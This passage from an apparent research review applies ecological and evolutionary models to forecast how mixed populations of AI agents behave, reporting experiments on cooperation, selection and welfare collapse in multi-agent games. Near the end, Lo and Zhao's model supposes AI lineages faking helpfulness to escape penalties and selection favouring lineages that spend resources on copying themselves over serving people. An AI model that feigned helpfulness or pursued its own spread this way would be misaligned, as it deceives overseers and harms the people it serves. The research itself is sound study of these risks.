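d*N<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *r<sub>i</sub>* *N<sub>i</sub>* (1 − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *α<sub>ij</sub>* *N<sub>j</sub>* / *K<sub>i</sub>*)

The coefficient *α<sub>ij</sub>* measures how much one more member of species *j* holds back species *i*, compared with one more member of species *i*, so *α<sub>ii</sub>* is 1. Suppose every species would reach a size of 1 alone. Two species coexist if both coefficients between them are below 1. If only *α<sub>ij</sub>* is above 1, species *i* dies out. If both are above 1, the species that starts with a large enough lead survives and the other dies out.

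In *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017) tested an even simpler method on eight species of soil bacteria. They grew the species in pairs and recorded only which survived. Their rule predicts that the survivors in a larger mixture will all be able to coexist in pairs, and that any species that loses to one of them will die out. For mixtures of three species, the rule was right about 90 per cent of the time. To do as well with seven or eight species, they also needed the results for groups of three. An earlier conference abstract, *Predicting community composition from pairwise interactions*, reports that the Lotka–Volterra equations could describe most of the pairs, and that predictions succeeded for communities made up only of such pairs.

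The method can still work when the species change somewhat. *Community composition of microbial microcosms follows simple assembly rules at evolutionary timescales* (Meroz, Tovi and colleagues, 2021) followed 87 communities of two or three bacterial species for about 400 generations. The composition of most communities changed as the bacteria evolved, but replicates changed in similar ways, and the changes in groups of three matched those in pairs.

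### Why pairs can mislead

The review *Multi-Replicated Enrichment Communities as a Model System in Microbial Ecology* notes that the survival rule loses accuracy as communities grow and can fail even in the Lotka–Volterra equations. An invented example shows why. Species 1 and 2 inhibit each other weakly, with coefficients of 0.2. Each of them inhibits species 3 with a coefficient of 0.7, and species 3 inhibits each of them with a coefficient of 0.5. Because all the coefficients are below 1, every pair coexists, so the rule predicts that all three species will survive together.

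But species 1 and 2 each settle at a size of 1/1.2, or 0.83. Their combined pressure on species 3 is 0.7 × 0.83 × 2 = 1.17, which is above 1, so species 3 dies out even though it could survive with either rival alone. The equations predict this correctly from pairs alone because they include the strength of each effect, not only the list of survivors.

A true three-way effect is harder to handle, because the presence of one species changes how two others affect each other. For example, one kind of bacteria might break down a poison that a second kind uses against a third. Measuring only the second and third together would not reveal this. Eight species form 56 groups of three to test, and 20 species form 1,140.

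Three-way effects are probably common among AI agents because they can see and respond to a whole group. In the public goods game, for example, Gemini's typical group-minded strategy cooperated only after all three opponents had cooperated, while Claude's required only one to have done so. Against a single opponent, both strategies cooperate if the other agent did. Testing in pairs would therefore show no difference between them, even though they behave very differently in a group of four.

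### May's limit on stability

Even a forecaster who knew every pair would still have to ask whether the predicted mixture is stable. The ecologist Robert May showed in 1972, in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, that a rough answer needs only three numbers. May imagined a community of *S* species at equilibrium, where each species left to itself would return to its usual size at a rate of 1 after a disturbance. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, and the strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. When *S* is large, the community almost certainly recovers from small disturbances if

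*σ*√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly does not if the left-hand side is above 1. With *σ* = 0.2 and a quarter of the possible effects present, the limit is 100 species. Doubling the strength of the effects lowers it to 25. Many ecologists had believed that richer communities were more stable, and May's result implied that random complexity has the opposite effect.

Neither real ecosystems nor populations of AI agents are random. Models from different providers share training data and make similar mistakes, so their effects on one another are unlikely to be independent. It is also unclear what *S* should count. A market whose agents run on four models has only four types if the model determines how an agent responds, but thousands if each company's instructions matter as much. The lesson for forecasters is that stability can disappear as types are added, even if no new type is more disruptive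 than the existing ones.

### A comparable test with AI agents

Bacteria in these experiments compete to survive, so the forecast is a list of survivors. With AI agents the outcome is more often a behaviour, such as how often they break rules. (Changes in how many agents of each type there are come under selection.) Let *a<sub>ij</sub>* be the rate at which an agent of type *i* breaks rules when all the others are of type *j*. In a large, well-mixed population, a forecast from pairs is then

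Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x<sub>i</sub>* *x<sub>j</sub>* *a<sub>ij</sub>*

Suppose type A breaks rules in 5 per cent of its actions among its own kind but in only 1 per cent among type B, while type B never breaks them. If the two types are mixed in equal shares, averaging their rates among their own kind gives 2.5 per cent. The forecast from pairs also counts how each type acts around the other, so it averages four rates, (5 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, and gives 1.5 per cent. This forecast assumes that agents of every type act equally often and that the effects of different companions average out. If a mixture departed clearly from the forecast, that would be evidence that at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

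For four models, a town-sized version would need four uniform towns and 12 towns with one agent of one model among nine of another. Emergence AI ran the four uniform towns and one full mixture, but no partial mixtures. Running each of the 16 towns 20 times, for 15 simulated days per run, would take 320 runs and 4,800 simulated days, though the runs could be done in parallel. Researchers would also have to rotate the roles among the models and decide beforehand how to count towns whose agents die early.

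The researchers would then publish forecasts for mixtures of three and four models before running any of them. The forecast from pairs would be useful only if its improvement over the simple average were larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same mixture. Lee's markets come closest to this design, since they include every uniform market, every even split between two models, and a mixture of all four. Completing the design would take a few hundred more runs, covering markets with three models and some in which one seller uses one model and the other three use another.

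## How selection changes the make-up of the population

A forecast for a mixed population starts from the share of agents of each type, and those shares can change. Suppose type A agents never break a rule, type B agents break one in 10 per cent of their actions, and nine users in ten run type A. The forecast violation rate is then 1 per cent. If type B earns more, users will start switching to it, a process that biologists and game theorists call selection. Once type B's share reaches 60 per cent, the violation rate is 6 per cent, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

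### A social dilemma in numbers

Selection does the most harm in a social dilemma, where the choice that is best for each participant leaves the group worse off. Willis and colleagues mention a real case in which programs gathering training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting websites and knocked some offline.

Their public goods game has the same structure. Contributions double in value and the whole group shares them equally. In a group of *n*, a contributor gets back 2/*n* of its own unit, so contributing lowers its payoff by 1 − 2/*n*, whatever the others do. That loss is 0.5 a round in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64. In both groups, agents earn twice as much if everyone contributes as they do if nobody does, but the gain from keeping one's unit is almost twice as large in the bigger group.

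### How users copy one another

To turn payoffs into changing shares, a forecaster needs a rule for how users switch. Willis and colleagues let each user look at one randomly chosen peer and copy that peer's choice of agent with probability

*P*(copy) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(*π<sub>j</sub>* − *π<sub>i</sub>*)</sup>)

where *π<sub>i</sub>* is the user's own payoff, *π<sub>j</sub>* is the peer's, and *β* is the strength of selection. They scaled payoffs from 0 to 1 and set *β* to 1. Equal payoffs then give an even chance of copying, and the largest possible gap gives a 73 per cent chance, so users often copy someone who is doing worse.

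Suppose, for example, that 512 users play in random groups of 64, and half of them run agents that always contribute while the rest run agents that always keep their unit. The keepers earn 0.97 more a round on average, which is about 0.33 on the scale from 0 to 1. A contributor who looks at a keeper therefore switches with probability 0.58, and a keeper who looks at a contributor switches with probability 0.42. About 128 contributors look at a keeper and about 128 keepers look at a contributor, so about 74 users switch to keeping and 54 switch to contributing. The contributors' share falls from 50 to 46 per cent in a single step. If the gap in earnings stayed the same, their share would be below 1 per cent after about 27 steps.

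### Welfare as the selfish share rises

Real agents rarely contribute every time or keep every time. Willis and colleagues therefore used the strategies whose behavioural fingerprints they had measured, 512 for each combination of game, model and attitude. Before letting users choose, they mixed each model's two kinds of strategy in varying proportions, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They ran 20 rounds and drew each mixture 200 times. They scaled the group's total payoff so that 0 per cent is the lowest total the game allows and 100 per cent is the highest.

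In the public goods game, welfare collapsed in Claude's and GPT's groups once about 60 per cent of the strategies were self-interested. Groups of only GPT's self-interested strategies earned close to the minimum. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was self-interested, because those strategies often started by contributing.

Payoffs in the collective risk game are highest when exactly half the group contributes, so groups with only group-minded strategies contributed too much. To reach high welfare, about 40 per cent of strategies had to be group-minded with Claude, 45 per cent with GPT and 50 per cent with Gemini. When most strategies were self-interested, larger groups did worse with every model.

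In the common pool game, where agents harvest a stock that regrows, Gemini did well in groups of 4 whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 even its group-minded strategies reached only half the possible welfare. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies did well at every size. A test on groups of 4 would therefore have ranked the models wrongly for larger groups.

### Five hundred and twelve users choose their agents

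In the last experiment, each of 512 users had one of six combinations of model and attitude. In every generation, each user's agent played four games in random groups of 4 or 64, and the users then applied the copying rule. Users could see a peer's model, attitude and payoff but not their strategy, so anyone who switched drew a new strategy at random from the matching set. Each user's model and attitude also had a 0.25 per cent chance per generation of being replaced at random. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs.

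| Game | Group size | Group-minded users | Welfare | Most common combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, self-interested (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, self-interested (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, self-interested (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, self-interested (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, group-minded (43%) |
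| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, self-interested (38%) |

In groups of 64, self-interest won in all three games and welfare collapsed. The 23 per cent for collective risk also counts as a collapse, because a group of 64 scores 24 per cent on this scale when nobody contributes.

The game and the group size also affected which model spread. GPT's self-interested strategies made up 9 per cent of the population in the public goods game with groups of 4, and 65 per cent with groups of 64. Someone who knew only which model was most popular at the start could not have predicted this difference.

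Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the better results in small groups in the public goods and common pool games. Smaller groups are more likely to consist entirely of group-minded agents by chance, and if those groups earn much more than the rest, users have a reason to copy their members. In the public goods game with randomly formed groups, this works only if agents respond to one another, because agents that always contribute would still earn about 0.5 a round less, on average, than agents that never do.

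A simplified calculation shows why size matters so much. Suppose group-minded agents contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else has just done so, which is roughly how Gemini's typical group-minded strategy behaved. Self-interested agents never contribute. Over 20 rounds, a group-minded agent loses 1 − 2/*n* in the first round, but it gains 19 if the rest of its group is group-minded too. If the share of such agents is *x*, the chance of that is *x*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and being group-minded pays when

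19*x*<sup>*n*−1</sup> > 1 − 2/*n*

This requires a share above 30 per cent in groups of 4 and above 95 per cent in groups of 64. These shares are tipping points, and a half-and-half mixture is above the one for groups of 4 but far below the one for groups of 64. More forgiving strategies would not need every member to contribute, but they would be easier to exploit.

The results changed little when agents played 16 games per generation instead of four. The strength of selection, *β*, mattered more. In the public goods game with groups of 64, the group-minded share was 23 per cent and welfare was 19 per cent when *β* was a quarter of its original value. When *β* was four times its original value, the share fell to 4 per cent and welfare to 1 per cent. Larger groups did worse at every setting.

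The attitude users choose does not always predict welfare. In the common pool game with groups of 4, strengthening selection from *β* = 1 to *β* = 4 cut the group-minded share from 56 to 12 per cent, yet welfare rose from 91 to 94 per cent. Gemini's self-interested strategies had taken over, and in small groups they harvest with restraint.

Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive". It identifies the states that copying pushes a population towards, but a generation in the simulation doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. They ran the copying experiment only for groups of 4 and 64.

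### Selection among agents that meet in pairs

Results are much more favourable when agents meet two at a time. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat). Each of 12 agents played 1,000 rounds against every other agent. The program then replaced a randomly chosen agent with a copy of another, chosen with a probability proportional to its total payoff. It repeated this until all 12 had the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share.

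When the population started with four agents of each kind, aggressive agents took over in 4 to 19 per cent of runs, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The payoffs between pairs explain why they took over so rarely. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 a round against one another and 2.09 to 2.26 against other kinds. Its cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 against aggressive ones and about 3 against non-aggressive ones. In the balanced population, a cooperative agent therefore earns about 2.47 a round and an aggressive one 2.08.

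With eight aggressive agents out of 12, the same calculation gives 1.94 for both types, so neither has an advantage. Aggression took over in 66 per cent of runs, almost the same as its starting share of 67 per cent. In this case, a table of pairwise payoffs is enough to find the tipping point.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test on four newer models, with 500 runs per setting. From a balanced start, the cooperative attitude took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude did in the other two. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested four Chinese models. The table shows how often aggression took over, with ranges across three kinds of prompt. With noise, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

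| Model | Balanced start | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 13–19% | 35–66% | 59–63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16% | 36–50% | 41–61% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
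| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9–16% | 37–48% | 72–75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1–14% | 19–43% | 58–77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2–18% | 17–57% | 55–63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8–23% | 45–70% | 66–80% |

Aggressive strategies rarely take over from a balanced start, and this result is firm. It is much less certain how often cooperative strategies beat neutral ones, because the two behave almost identically. For the Chinese models, cooperation came first in 6 of 12 combinations, but this rose to 9 when a different model translated a tenth of the strategies into code.

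Prompts can affect the outcome as much as the choice of model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted to criticise and rewrite its own strategies, the rate of aggressive takeovers rose from 2 to 23 per cent in populations that started balanced, and from 12 to 59 per cent in those that started with an aggressive majority. The revised aggressive strategies cooperated more and earned nearly as much as the cooperative ones. Noise also helps aggressive strategies, probably because agents can't tell deliberate cheating from an accident and so have less reason to retaliate.

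Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that, among the four newer models, the provider correlates most strongly with the outcome, but the evidence is thin. With the plainest prompt and a balanced start, only Gemini 3.1 Pro differed clearly from the rest, including Google's other model. Each model had written the code for its own strategies, so programming skill may explain part of the differences. Using one translator for all four Chinese models removed that problem, and they still ranged from 1 to 9 per cent. Their average was 5 per cent, the same as for the four Western models.

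Zúñiga Bolívar also notes the tension with the results for large groups and leaves open whether group size or the copying rule explains it. The experiment with 512 users suggests that group size explains much of it, because the same rule preserved much more cooperation in groups of 4 than in groups of 64. An agent in an anonymous group can retaliate only by withdrawing its contribution, which hurts everyone, whereas retaliation in a pair hurts only the partner that cheated.

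### Reputation, and strategies rewritten at each step

In an older study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (first released in 2024), Vallinder and Hughes (2025) had 12 agents play a donor game with information about one another's past. In each round, a donor decides how much of its resources to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The donor sees how much the recipient gave when it was last a donor, how generous the agent it gave to had been before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half survives. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. The experiment runs for ten generations.

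Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more over the generations, those running GPT-4o gave less, and those running Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no consistent trend. In the best Claude run, the agents that survived were often the more generous ones, which suggests that others rewarded generosity. In one version, agents could spend resources to punish others, and only Claude agents used this to raise their earnings. Five runs of the same model could end very differently, so one run is a poor guide to how another will end.

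Copying successful agents may not explain all of these trends. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that new agents might change their strategies in one direction even without selection. Suppose agents give 40 per cent on average, the survivors give 44, and the newcomers who read the survivors' advice give 50. The next generation, half survivors and half newcomers, averages 47 per cent. Selection accounts for 4 points of the 7-point rise, and the newcomers' changes to the survivors' strategies account for the other 3. A forecaster therefore has to measure how a model revises a strategy it is handed, for example by running the same process with survivors chosen at random.

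The pattern of contacts also matters. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 generations, with strategies written as prompts that could mutate and spread. Cooperation was highest on networks with a few well-connected hubs. It fluctuated widely when every agent was connected to every other, or when all were connected only to one central agent. It also drifted downwards when the prompts were in Hindi, so a trend measured in English may not hold in other languages.

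### Lineages that fail together

Lo and Zhao ask what selection does over much longer periods, and whether it favours AI systems that help people. Their unit is the lineage, a set of running instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family or training recipe. They measure a lineage's size in computing power, so a large model counts as several instances. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes a few months to a year.

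An instance can spend all its resources on producing more instances, or use a fraction *c* of those resources to provide a service to people. If all AI lineages benefit from a healthier human population, rival lineages that don't help still get the benefit and can spend all their resources on producing more instances. Helping people in general is thus a public good among AI lineages, and selection works against it.

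Shared failures can reverse this. Instances with the same weights and infrastructure can all fail at once, and Lo and Zhao suppose that this happens in each generation with probability *p*. People then restore each helpful instance with probability *s* and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal times, but if people can identify it perfectly (*s* = 1) and it can't restore itself, the first shared failure wipes it out. Helping slows a lineage's growth slightly but protects it against these rare failures.

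Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. If people offer no reward except restoration, that lineage helps in a share *f* of cases, where

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

Here *a* is the lineage's own ability to restore instances, relative to people's. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. Suppose failures strike in 5 per cent of generations and helping uses 10 per cent of resources. If people always restore the right kind of instance and the lineage cannot restore instances itself, *f* is 50 per cent. If people restore the right kind only 90 per cent of the time, *f* falls to 38 per cent. If *a* is also 0.2, *f* is 14 per cent, and if *a* is 0.4, *f* is zero.

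Targeting help has its own free-rider problem, because judging which systems deserve it takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Restricting unhelpful systems can also backfire. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, judges misclassify 10 per cent of instances, helping reduces growth by 10 per cent and faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 per cent. Honest helpers grow fastest only when the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of an unhelpful instance's copies. A harsher penalty hurts misjudged helpers so much that faking becomes the better strategy.

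The insurance argument assumes that instances of a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others don't. But copies of one model often make the same choice, as the experiments on likeness showed. If a whole lineage always acted as one, mixing would have no advantage, and selection would generally favour helping always or never. Lo and Zhao acknowledge this, and present their thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody has good estimates of *p*, *c* or *s*. Selection can also be slow. In their simulations, a population took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to the favoured share, or well over a century at a few months per generation.

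### Responses the models leave out

Developers are largely missing from these models. In Willis and colleagues' work, users choose from a fixed set of strategies, but a provider could change its model or default instructions within days and alter every payoff at once. Selection also acts on what developers build. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model as an organism, fine-tuning and distillation as reproduction, and benchmark scores as fitness. If the benchmarks test each agent on its own, a model that ruins shared resources can still score well and be fine-tuned or distilled into many new models.

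Agents in the large-group games can't form reputations because they know how many others contributed but not which ones. Vallinder and Hughes' results suggest that information about the past helps some models and not others. Reputation also requires identities that agents can't easily discard.

Rules could change the payoffs directly, for example by fining agents that keep their unit in the public goods game. If a regulator catches half of these agents, the fine must exceed 1 in a group of 4 to make contributing worthwhile. In a group of 64 it must exceed about 1.94, which is almost as much as an agent earns in a round when everyone contributes. A forecaster would have to include the fine and the chance of detection in the payoffs before applying the copying rule.

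Willis and colleagues' users respond only to payoffs. They have no brand loyalty, and switching takes no effort or money. If only one user in ten reconsidered in each generation, the population would take about ten times as long to reach the same end state, and users who never switch would change the end state. The users also cannot give up on agents altogether, as real people can. In the public goods game with groups of 64, they end up earning about 1.04 a round, when 2 was possible, and they stay because the peers they look at do no better. If doing the task by hand were worth 1.2 a round, many real users would leave before the population reached that state. A website could shut the agents out even sooner, as United did.
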